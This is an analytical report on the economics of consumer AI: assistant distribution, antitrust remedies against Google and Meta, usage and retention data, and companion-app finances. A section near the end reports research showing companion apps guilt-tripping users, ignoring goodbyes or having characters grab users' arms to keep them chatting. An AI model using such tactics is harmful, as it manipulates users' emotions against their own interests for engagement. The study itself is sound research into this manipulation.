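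Threads lost four-fifths of its daily users in a month. A start-up would probably have closed after that, but Meta could show Threads to the same people again each time it improved. Meta could use this advantage again if Muse disappoints people at first. But Threads also benefited from the many people who wanted to leave X and from Instagram users' contacts, which help a social network far more than an assistant.

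Gemini is a cleaner test because Google's reach hardly changed while the product did. The Gemini app had about 450 million monthly users in July 2025. In late August Google released an image editor that became hugely popular, and by October the app had 650 million. Google had been promoting Gemini through Android and Search all along, but usage took off when it added a feature people wanted. Distribution seems to help a good product spread faster but do little for a mediocre one.

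Google can also show AI to people who haven't chosen to use it. Its AI Overviews, the written answers above ordinary search results, reached 2 billion people a month by mid-2025. MBI Deep Dives argues that such answers give people less reason to try ChatGPT. It cites Similarweb data showing that, after two years of growth, the share of visitors to Google's website who also visited ChatGPT's was 14.3% in August 2025 and 14.1% in February 2026 (misprinted in the source as February 2025).

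The data shows a pause in web use and leaves out people who use ChatGPT's app. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by about half between November 2025 and September 2026, so MBI Deep Dives was wrong to read the pause as a sign that ChatGPT was running out of new free users. AI Overviews have probably done more to keep people on Google than to take them from OpenAI.

OpenAI can now promote Dots to ChatGPT's large audience, much as Meta promotes Muse to its own users. A new company would now compete with Meta, Google, Apple and OpenAI, which makes MBI Deep Dives's view of start-ups more plausible than it would have been in 2022.

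### Leaving one assistant, or using two

People can try a second assistant without leaving the first. A student can use ChatGPT for chemistry homework and Muse to find cheap trainers. Economists call this multi-homing. It weakens a company's hold on its users, even though they aren't counted as having left.

Surprisingly few people used more than one AI assistant in late 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users also visited another big developer's assistant, and that only 9% of consumers who paid for one of the leading AI products paid for more than one. Muse's rapid rise up the App Store suggests that more people now use two. Even so, the earlier figures are a reason to doubt that people will keep moving to whichever model is best, since most weren't looking at alternatives.

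Users who want to leave ChatGPT can do so quickly. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic refused its terms, and some users quit ChatGPT in protest. The app-data firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day, and Anthropic's Claude went to the top of the App Store. But by August, ChatGPT's worldwide audience was larger than before the protest.

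Within days, Anthropic released a tool for people who wanted to bring their history to Claude. The user pastes a prompt into ChatGPT asking it to list everything it remembers about them, then pastes the answer into Claude. Google added a similar tool to Gemini later that month, along with a way to upload old conversations. ChatGPT has let people download their chats since 2023, so OpenAI can't easily keep their history from a rival.

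Tools that transfer information between AI assistants copy facts better than learned preferences. A user can give Claude a list that says she is vegetarian, but the list may omit preferences ChatGPT picked up from her corrections and never wrote down. Reconnecting email and other accounts takes only minutes. Few people would refuse a clearly better agent to avoid that work, but many might delay switching.

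Nobody seems to have published good evidence on whether a chatbot's memory of past conversations keeps people from leaving. People with long histories tend to be loyal, but they have long histories because they already liked the product. OpenAI may be able to answer the question, because when it let ChatGPT draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations in April 2025, it at first left out the European Union, Britain and a few other countries. If memory makes people stay, cancellations should have fallen more where the feature was available, but OpenAI hasn't released that comparison.

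People may be less likely to use several personal agents at once than several chatbots. Two chatbots can harmlessly answer the same question, but two agents that watch the same inbox might both accept an invitation or each buy the same birthday present. People could use one agent for shopping and another for email, but many will find it simpler to let one agent do most things. If so, the first agent that people trust with their accounts will be harder to displace than ChatGPT has been, and companies have good reason to lose money now to build that agent.

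### The US case against Google

Courts can take away part of the advantage. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and his remedies cover AI because he came to see chatbots as a possible threat to that monopoly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bars Google from requiring phone makers to install Gemini in order to get its app store, Google Play. Google may still pay to make Gemini the default, but each contract can last no more than a year. It also can't pay Apple to be the default in Siri on the condition that it is also the default in Safari, and Apple must remain free to promote rivals.

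Shorter contracts let rivals bid more often, but they don't make it easier to win. Suppose a phone maker auctions its default assistant position for a year, and the position brings 50 million users. If OpenAI earns $20 from each user, it loses money on any bid above $1 billion. If Google earns $60 from each, it can bid up to $3 billion, and it needs to bid only slightly more than $1 billion to win.

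The Justice Department makes much the same argument in its appeal. It wants a ban on Google's search payments, which Mehta rejected because he feared it would hurt the companies that receive them. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state governments warn that without a ban Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". But if Apple kept Google as the default after a ban because iPhone owners prefer it, Google would keep the searches and save about $20 billion a year.

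Google is appealing the whole ruling. It argues that Apple and the browser company Mozilla "sensibly chose" its search engine because it gave their users the best experience and would earn the two companies the most money, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

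Mehta also ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, including certain AI companies, and to sell them search results. A competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its American queries in the first year, and that limit then falls over five years. This could help AI assistants, which often search the web before they answer. The remedies took effect on 3 February, but by late May Google had not had to hand over any data, because officials hadn't settled the privacy rules or who would qualify (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). In October Google was still objecting that enforcers wanted more than the judge had ordered (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

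### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

European regulators have acted faster against Meta. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's tools for businesses. The ban took effect in January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta in December to suspend the ban there while it investigated. Meta let chatbots stay on Italian numbers but began charging about 6 euro cents for each reply they sent. At ten replies a day, one user would cost a chatbot company about €17 a month, more than ten times what OpenAI earns per weekly ChatGPT user.

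Meta offered paid access elsewhere in Europe too, but the European Commission rejected it. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the Commission's investigation (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026), and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, complaining that some of the world's largest companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for.

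The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that rivals don't need WhatsApp. The argument is convincing for ChatGPT, which added hundreds of millions of users in the year it lost access to WhatsApp, but much less so for a small Spanish start-up such as Luzia, whose assistant began as a WhatsApp contact.

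Even with free access for rivals, Meta has the better position. Meta AI has its own button inside WhatsApp, while users who want a rival have to find its number and start a chat. The Italian authority opened its investigation in July 2025, before Meta banned rivals, over how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. If regulators made Meta offer a choice of assistants behind that button, Meta would lose far more of its advantage than it does by letting rivals back in.

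## What people use consumer AI for, and whether they keep using it

A company with a large audience can put its assistant in front of many people, and its earnings then depend on what they use it for and whether they keep coming back. Economists have good data on how people use chatbots, but personal agents are so new that nobody knows how many people will still use one after a year.

### What people ask ChatGPT

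The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Work messages more than tripled over that year, while private messages grew eightfold. More than two-thirds of the growth in private use happened within groups of people who had joined at the same time. People seem to have found more private uses for ChatGPT the longer they had it, which supports the case for consumer AI as a business.

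Less encouragingly, Orland (2025) noted in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* that established users had each been sending about the same number of messages for three months, so the latest growth came from newer users.

Most of the study's authors worked for OpenAI, which gave them data that nobody outside the company can see. They randomly sampled messages sent on the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the sample at 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. To protect privacy, a language model classified the messages and no human read them. It labeled each message by whether it was probably part of someone's job, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. The model's instructions, which the programmer cipherself reproduces in *openai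 classifier prompts*, give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work.

Many messages are harder to sort than these. A nurse who asks about a drug's side effects may be at work or looking after her mother, and the model had no information about anyone's occupation. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* criticises the split between work and private life on similar grounds, and notes that the researchers checked their classifiers against human judgement on only 149 conversations. Those came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with a free research chatbot. A newer academic paper, also called *How people use ChatGPT*, finds that WildChat overstates programming by four to seven times compared with a broader sample. It adds that outsiders can't rerun such studies with a different classifier, because the companies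 publish only summary statistics.

The 73% figure could therefore be off by several points. The trend is more reliable, because a classifier that made the same mistakes throughout would be unlikely to produce a 20-point rise in a year.

Practical guidance made up 28% of ChatGPT messages, writing another 28%, and looking for information 21%. Tutoring and teaching, which fall under practical guidance, were 10% of all messages, so a good deal of "non-work" use is homework. Programming was only 4%. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* highlights how few people treated ChatGPT as a friend, with 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% for games or role-play. People who want a companion may prefer an app designed to be one.

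Only about 2% of messages in the study were about products to buy. But shopping is the most common use of Muse, so what people did with a chatbot in 2025 is a poor guide to what they will do with an agent that can pay for things. The study's other findings give more reason to doubt that people want agents. About half of all messages in mid-2025 asked for information or advice, and the share that asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code, had fallen over the year. Private use was growing fastest in requests that a chatbot can already answer without acting for the user.

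The study is also weak evidence of where the money is. It left out company plans and coding tools that run on OpenAI's models, so personal use makes up less than 73% of all AI use. It also measured use in messages, so the question about pimples counts as much as a request to rewrite a 40-page report for a client. By mid-2025 more than 700 million weekly users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025). That is about 25 messages per user each week.

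### Newer figures on work and private life

Surveys that count people instead of messages show the same shift. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly ask working-age Americans whether they use generative AI. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share using it outside work rose from 36% to 49%, while the share using it for work rose from 33% to 37%. Deming also co-wrote the ChatGPT study, but the survey doesn't rely on OpenAI's data or use a model to classify messages by purpose.

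Claude's users lean more towards work. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 46% of conversations in its chat app as work, 35% as personal and 19% as coursework. By February 2026, personal use had risen to 42% and coursework had fallen to 12%, while work use had hardly changed. The academic calendar probably explains part of this shift. Programmers were also moving to Claude Code, which is excluded from these figures, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's business was becoming less dependent on work.

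Microsoft studied 37.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Copilot from January to September 2025. On phones, health was the leading topic at every hour of the day. On computers, work and careers led between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. People seem to use the same assistant for different things depending on the device, which is one more reason to be careful with a single figure for "consumer use".

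OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. These may be among the most valuable conversations people have with a chatbot, but few companies would be comfortable showing adverts to a parent worried about a child's health.

Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for the agents released in September. Meta says frequent uses of Muse include shopping, personal productivity, and connecting it to services such as email and calendars.

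### Accounts, users, time and retention

The same product can look like a success or a disappointment depending on what a company counts. Suppose 1,000 people install an app in March. At the end of the month, 400 of them have opened it in the past week and 150 have opened it that day. Another 2,000 people install it in April. At the end of April, 800 of the new users and 200 of the original group are using it weekly, so total weekly users have risen from 400 to 1,000 even though weekly use in the original group has halved.

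The company can now truthfully announce that it has 3,000 accounts and that weekly users have risen from 400 to 1,000 in a month, even though half of March's weekly users have left. This loss shows up only in retention, which tracks the March group over time. If new people stop joining, the weekly total will fall.

The number of accounts is the weakest evidence that people keep using a product, because it falls only when people delete them. The number of weekly users is better evidence, but one accidental tap can count as a week's use. Daily use is a good measure for something people want every day, such as messages from friends, but it is too strict for an agent that books two holidays a year.

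Time spent is even harder to interpret. Facebook sells more adverts when people stay longer, and AI companions are designed for long sessions. But an agent that takes three minutes to find a plumber is better than one that takes half an hour. When Zuckerberg said in October that the average person's time with Meta AI had doubled since April, he presumably meant that people liked the new models more. They may also have been asking longer follow-up questions, and it is impossible to tell without knowing what they got done.

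Retention is the most useful of these measures, although its usual definition is strict. Seven-day retention normally means the share of people who open an app on the seventh day after they install it. Someone who uses it on the sixth and eighth days, but not the seventh, counts as absent. If retention is 30%, some of the other 70% may still use the app.

Agents that act without a prompt make use harder to measure. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, based on internal Meta data from about the start of October, reported that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it "in some way". The other million or so may have read something useful that Muse prepared, or they may have tapped a notification and closed it. An agent could also renew someone's parking permit without her opening the app, and she would count as inactive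 that week even though it had done what she wanted.

### Muse's first three months

Zuckerberg said that about 25% of the 10 million people who had set up Muse by 21 October used it on any given day, which would be roughly 2.5 million daily users. According to 东方财富网's translation of the call, he also said that Muse's retention was more than twice that of Threads at its launch and higher than other AI apps' early retention, and that Muse Wonder, Meta's newest model, had improved it further.

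Setting up an agent takes more commitment than downloading one, but it isn't the same as using it. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, a report for the Associated Press, repeats Meta's claim that people had set up accounts. The headline of Osmonbekov's Fortune story described the same people as having "used" Muse, and most of them probably had, at least once.

Threads is a low bar because its first users left quickly, so outside estimates are more helpful. *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives totals for the start of October that suggest about 60% of people who had downloaded Muse were prompting it each week. That is a high share, although nobody had had the app for more than about three weeks.

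Sensor Tower estimated that Muse reached 10.2 million American downloads in 40 days, which only 11 other apps had done. 男子ハック's *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026), a Japanese report on the estimates, adds that most of those 11 were games and that ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million American downloads in its first 40 days. The comparison favors Muse because ChatGPT had been available on the web for six months when its phone app came out.

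Meta also advertised Muse heavily. The app accounted for an estimated 39% of Meta's own advertising spending in the first part of October, up from 23% in September, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Advertising can increase downloads, but it is much less effective at making people open an app two weeks later, so retention is a better test than downloads. Muse's retention had improved a lot by December.

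The table combines Sensor Tower's figures from 男子ハック with newer ones from 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026), which reports research by Sensor Tower and Morgan Stanley.

| Time since installing | Muse, 20 September | Muse, 4 December | Facebook | Average of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about 73% | 73% | | |
| 3 days | 40% | 51% | | |
| 7 days | 30% | 45% | 43% | 19% |
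| 14 days | 23% | 37% | 38% | 16% |

The September figures fit Meta's own statement quite well. If 30% of people open Muse a week after installing it and 23% do after two weeks, a mix of newer and older users could average 25% on a given day.

These early figures moved Meta's shares, which rose about 4% on 12 October after outside data on Muse's retention came out. Moadel (2026), in *Meta Climbs 4% on Muse Retention Data*, noted that the same numbers were already being used against the company. Muse was doing much better than other AI apps, but most people who installed it still weren't opening it a week later.

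The improvement since then is the best evidence so far that agents could become a habit. One-day retention hasn't changed, so first impressions are about the same, but more people now come back in the second week. Better models probably helped. The mix of users may have changed too, since many of the people who rushed to install Muse in September were presumably just curious, and Meta has since launched it in six more countries.

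Matching Facebook is less impressive than it sounds, because almost everyone who wants Facebook already has it. Many of its new installations come from people who have bought a new phone or want to check one thing, so they are a poor guide to how the billions of long-time users behave. At the end of 2023, about two-thirds of Facebook's monthly users used it on a given day. In October, a quarter of everyone who had set up Muse used it on a given day.

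金融界 also reports that Muse averaged 510,000 downloads a day over the latest 30 days, almost twice the 260,000 of its first 30. But about 70% of recent downloads came from outside the United States, which leaves roughly 150,000 a day in the US. Downloads there have therefore fallen well below their level at launch, and the growth comes from new countries. The 700 million "users" in the headline are the people with internet access in the eight countries where Muse is available.

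At those rates, people had downloaded Muse between 30 and 37 million times by early December. If a quarter of them use it on a given day, Muse has perhaps 8 or 9 million daily users, while ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Muse has started very well, but there is no outside data yet on its users beyond two weeks, which is too short a period to show whether they will keep using it.

### What people would ask an agent to do

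Most people may not have much for an agent to do. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, likes Muse and Dots, but writes that most people "have absolutely no idea what to do with them". Someone might try an agent because a friend used it to cancel a gym membership, then cancel her own and not think of anything else to ask for. Siegler compares this to facing a blank page, and thinks that being able to ask for anything makes it worse.

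His answer is that the agent should start the conversation. A start-up called Instinct built its agent to message people from the beginning with things it could do for them, and Muse has a feed of suggestions. An agent with access to someone's email and calendar might notice that a school form is due on Friday, find the attachment and offer to fill it in, so the user doesn't have to think of the task. Siegler says he gets useful prompts like this every day, often about jobs he would otherwise have put off until it was too late.

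This is a good answer for people like Siegler, an investor and writer with a crowded inbox. A retired man who gets four emails a day gives an agent much less to notice. He might still value help with a hospital letter or an energy bill, but many of those arrive on paper or by phone.

Siegler accepts that people will turn off a proactive agent that sends too many messages, and that a suggestion can be "creepy" if it reveals how much the agent knows. The company that makes the agent still has an incentive to send too many, because every notification someone taps can raise its count of active users. Phone apps have already done this, and many people now ignore most of their notifications. An agent that gets only one in ten suggestions right may look popular in its first month but annoy people by its sixth.

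The approach also works only for people who connect their accounts. Siegler thinks this favours Google, which already has many people's email, over Meta and newer companies that still have to earn trust. He warns that one serious breach could put a service out of business.

Muse's rising retention suggests that more people are finding uses for it, and its proactive features may be part of the reason. Meta could test this by turning suggestions off for a random group of new users and comparing how many of them were still giving Muse tasks three months later with the share among other new users. It has very likely run such experiments but hasn't published any.

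### Why value to users is not revenue

People can benefit a lot from a product that earns the company little. If someone would pay up to $30 a month for an assistant and gets it free, she is $30 a month better off and the company earns nothing from her directly. If the company charges her $20, she is still $10 better off. Economists call this gain consumer surplus.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this surplus for generative AI by asking Americans how much they would want to be paid to give it up for a month. The average was $98. Multiplied by about 82 million users and 12 months, this comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024. Collis and Brynjolfsson compared it with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had earned from generative AI that year.

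Stanford University's AI Index estimated that AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, and reported that the median value per user had tripled in a year. The total had less than doubled since the 2024 estimate, even though more people were using AI. If the two estimates are comparable, the average value per user grew much less than the median. That probably means enthusiasts got most of the value at first and ordinary users have been catching up.

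These estimates show that free products matter to people, but they are a bad basis for a revenue forecast. People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Some of the value comes from using AI at work. The biggest problem is that Collis and Brynjolfsson asked about losing generative AI altogether. A student might want $98 to go without any chatbot for a month, but if ChatGPT started charging her $30, she could switch to Gemini for free. OpenAI can charge her only for what makes ChatGPT better than the free alternatives, which may be worth $5 to her.

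Companies usually seem to keep only a small share of the value their innovations create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States captured about 2% of that value between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got most of the rest, largely because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell.

Internet companies vary widely in the share of their services' value to users that they collect as revenue. In 2017 experiments by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers, the median American would want about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year, and the median Facebook user would want about $38 to give up Facebook for a month, or $456 for a year. Google's American revenue that year was about $190 for each internet user in the country, or about 1% of what search was worth to people. Facebook took in about $84 per user in the United States and Canada, or about 18% of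 what Facebook was worth to them.

Advertisers supplied nearly all of that money, so it didn't come directly out of the users' surplus. The amount depended on how much a company could charge businesses to reach its users, which had little to do with how much people would miss the product. ChatGPT may be in a similar position with homework and health questions, which people value highly but which rarely lead to a purchase.

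If AI companies captured 2% of the $172 billion, they would earn less than $4 billion a year from American consumers. At Facebook's 18%, they would earn about $31 billion. They would need to capture almost half to match Anthropic's current run rate of about $80 billion. Charging Americans for the chatbots they already use is therefore very unlikely to make consumer AI the larger business. Consumer AI companies would also need a lot of revenue from other countries, from merchants and advertisers, or from agents that people value far more than today's chatbots.

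## AI companions as a business

People might pay more for a chatbot they care about than for one that answers questions, and they should find a companion harder to replace. A man who has talked to the same AI girlfriend every night for a year may not switch to another just because it is free. A companion company might therefore keep more of the value it creates than an assistant company.

Results so far are discouraging. Character.AI, the best-known companion company, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

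### What people pay for

An assistant's job ends when it has answered the question, but a companion has a lasting character and remembers earlier conversations (Rijo, *Explaining companion chatbot*, 2026), so the conversation has no obvious end. Character.AI said in 2025 that its users spent an average of more than an hour a day with it. Maoxiang, a companion app from TikTok's owner ByteDance, gets 14.8 minutes per user a day, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (*字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？*, 2026). That is much less than Character.AI, but still more than ByteDance's general assistant, Doubao, gets.

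Companion users are often young. In a 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion, although the survey defined companions broadly. State attorneys general say that 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million American accounts belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Teenagers have plenty of time to chat but little money, which is one reason long use may not predict future revenue.

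Assistant subscribers mostly want better models and higher usage limits, while companion apps sell a closer relationship with a character. Character.AI charged $9.99 a month for extras such as voice calls with its characters, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Replika charged about $70 a year in 2023 and let only paying users make their companion a romantic partner.

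Maoxiang borrows more from mobile games. It sells a subscription for ¥25 a month (about $3.50), a virtual currency called "cat food" at 100 units for ¥1, and paid chapters of its characters' stories. 虎嗅网 describes one user who spent nearly ¥1,000 (about $140) in three months. Other apps sell gifts for the character, such as digital bouquets. These are better for the company than selling extra messages, because they cost almost nothing to supply, while every message needs computing. Most users buy none of this, so many apps also show adverts.

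### Talkie and Xingye

MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, runs the companion apps Talkie, for international users, and Xingye, for users in China. According to MiniMax's draft prospectus, the two apps together took in $0.8 million in 2023, $19.5 million in 2024 and $18.8 million in the first nine months of 2025, up 39% from the same months of 2024.

Advertising brought in $11.2 million of the nine-month total, subscriptions $6.6 million and purchases of virtual credits $1.0 million. Subscription revenue more than doubled in a year, while advertising revenue rose 13%. Either more people paid for subscriptions or the same people paid more, but subscription revenue started from a very low base.

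MiniMax's products had 27.6 million monthly users. If 20 million of them used Talkie or Xingye, those apps earned about 94 cents per user over the nine months, or $1.25 a year. About 1.8 million people paid for a MiniMax product during that period, equal to 6% of the monthly audience. The share who paid in a given month was probably lower.

Serving consumers took nearly all the revenue MiniMax earned from them, leaving a gross margin of 4.7%, compared with 69.4% on sales to enterprises. The consumer figure includes Hailuo, a video generator that may be more expensive to run than a chatbot. But in the first nine months of 2024, when Talkie and Xingye brought in all of MiniMax's consumer revenue, the company spent $1.24 on serving consumers for every dollar it received from them, though some of that may have gone on products it wasn't yet charging for. It also spent $84.9 million on promotion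 in 2024, almost four times its consumer revenue that year.

MiniMax began with companions but has since become mainly an enterprise company, moving towards coding and office work as much of the industry has. Its total revenue was $79 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and $116.6 million in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, revenue from consumers doubled, while revenue from enterprises and developers rose eightfold to 63% of the total, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The company credited the consumer growth to Hailuo and "other AI-native products".

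### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI's monthly users fell from 20 million in February 2025 to about 12 million when it filed for bankruptcy. Its revenue still grew, from about $30 million a year in mid-2025 to more than $5.3 million a month (about $64 million a year) by 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

Computing cost $56.1 million from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. With 12 million users, that is about 58 cents per user per month, against revenue of 44 cents. 虎嗅网 puts the company's total loss at $8 million to $9 million a month, so staff, lawyers and everything else must have cost roughly another $7 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy,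 but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The company had also tried to cut running costs with changes that made the product worse to use.

An app with devoted subscribers can still lose money. Suppose it has 100 users, and five of them pay $10 a month. After the app store takes 30%, the app keeps $35. The subscribers talk for hours and cost $3 each to serve, while the other 95 chat less and cost 30 cents each. Serving everyone costs $43.50, so the app loses $8.50 a month. It could break even by earning about 9 cents a month in adverts from each free user. It could also switch to a cheaper model, but the subscribers are paying for a character they love, and they may notice if it becomes duller.

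In December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's platform with a bid of just over $32 million, about six months' revenue. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's technology (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Bankruptcy auctions tend to produce low prices, and this sale excludes the accounts of under-18s. Even so, a buyer who expected users' attachment to bring in years of reliable profit would have had reason to bid far more.

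### Replika, xAI and the size of the market

Replika's parent company, Luka, is private and has published little about its finances. In 2023 Reuters reported that Replika had 2 million users, 250,000 of whom paid. If they all paid the annual price of $70, annual revenue was about $17.5 million, or nearly $9 per user. These user figures are the best evidence that a companion app can get an unusually large share of its users to pay, but they are more than three years old.

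xAI gave Grok animated companions in July 2025, starting with Ani, a flirtatious anime character. It doesn't report what they earn. Estimates from the app-data firm Appfigures, which TechCrunch published that month, suggest that they brought in users more than money. Grok's daily iPhone revenue had jumped from about $99,000 to $419,000 after the release of a new model, Grok 4, a few days earlier. When the companions arrived, downloads rose by about 40%, but revenue rose much less.

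The table compares these businesses with ChatGPT. The companion figures cover different years and definitions of a user, so only large differences mean much.

| Product | Users | Share who pay | Revenue per user, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (2026) | about 12 million a month | about 2% | about $5 |
| Talkie and Xingye (2025) | perhaps 20 million a month | at most 9% | about $1.25 |
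| Maoxiang (2024–26) | 1–2 million in most months | not published | about $4–$9, iPhone purchases only |
| Replika (2023) | 2 million | 12.5% | about $9 |
| ChatGPT (autumn 2026) | 1.2 billion a week | about 8% | about $20 |

The share of Character.AI users who pay is an estimate. According to 虎嗅网, the company's subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month, which is what 280,000 people would pay at full price.

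The companion app Maoxiang earned more from iPhone purchases in China in the first quarter of 2026 than any other generative AI app, including Doubao, which has more than 200 million daily users. This is impressive for a small app, but it is weaker evidence that companions can earn more than assistants in general, because Chinese companies compete so hard to offer their assistants for free. Maoxiang has earned just over $22 million on iPhones since it launched in March 2024, an amount ChatGPT earns from consumers in about ten hours.

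PYMNTS reports that companion apps together earned $150 million on mobile in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. Appfigures had estimated $82 million for the whole first half of 2025, so revenue may have more than tripled in a year, if the two estimates count the same apps. OpenAI made roughly $3.4 billion from consumers in the same quarter of 2026, judging by its later growth rates, so companion apps earned about 4% as much. The $150 million excludes payments on websites, where many sexually explicit services sell because app stores restrict them. Even if the true total were three times as large, it would be about 13% of OpenAI's consumer revenue.

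### Whether attached users pay and stay

Some people become attached enough to an AI to pay for it. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who thought of it as a friend protested so strongly that the company brought it back within days, for subscribers only. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 and said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. That would have been about 800,000 people, which is enough for a good small business but too few to matter much to ChatGPT.

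Replika had a similar experience in February 2023, when it blocked erotic role-play with its companions. Users wrote about the change as if a partner had died or lost their personality. Replika restored the feature for existing users the following month. Attachment had made those users loyal to a particular version of the product, so the company had trouble changing it. Character.AI had the same problem when it needed to cut its computing bill.

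Nobody seems to have published cancellation rates for the main companion apps. The subscription-software firm RevenueCat reported in 2026 that about 21% of annual subscribers to AI apps renewed after a year, compared with 31% for other apps. Companions are only some of those AI apps and may do better than the rest. But Character.AI lost about 40% of its monthly users in 20 months, which suggests that most of them were not deeply attached. Many probably came to role-play with a famous character and got bored. The ban on minors explains some of the loss, but by the attorneys general's count minors held only a tenth of American accounts. That count may miss minors who lied about their age.

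Companionship is a small part of what people use general chatbots for. It accounted for about 2% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, but that was still about 50 million messages a day, so there may be more companionship on ChatGPT than on most companion apps. ChatGPT users can get it free or as part of an ordinary subscription, which makes it harder for a separate companion app to charge them.

### Keeping people from saying goodbye

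A company that earns money from long conversations has a reason to make them hard to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues tested whether companion apps do this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They had a language model pose as a user, chat briefly with six popular companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Five of the apps, including Replika, Talkie and Character.AI, tried to stop the user from leaving in an average of 37% of cases. Talkie did it 57% of the time and Character.AI about 27%. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did.

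Some replies made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye, or had the character grab the user's arm. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the character had just taken.

The researchers then ran experiments in which about 3,300 American adults chatted with a companion and said goodbye. Some got an ordinary farewell and others got one of the manipulative replies. People who got an ordinary farewell sent hardly any further messages, while those who got the most effective manipulative replies sent up to 14 times as many. They stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

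In a final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. Clingy or controlling replies had the strongest effect. So a company that judges each change by how long conversations last could adopt a tactic that loses subscribers months later. The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they cancelled, and a reply that only makes people curious could still be profitable.

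### Loneliness and dependence

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI, led by Cathy Mengying Fang, ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 adults, who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal conversations, discuss impersonal topics or talk about whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

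Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text ones at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage disappeared among heavy users. People who had personal conversations with the chatbot were slightly lonelier but less dependent on it. Most clearly, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. The researchers didn't randomly assign how long people used it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were getting lonelier may have used it more.

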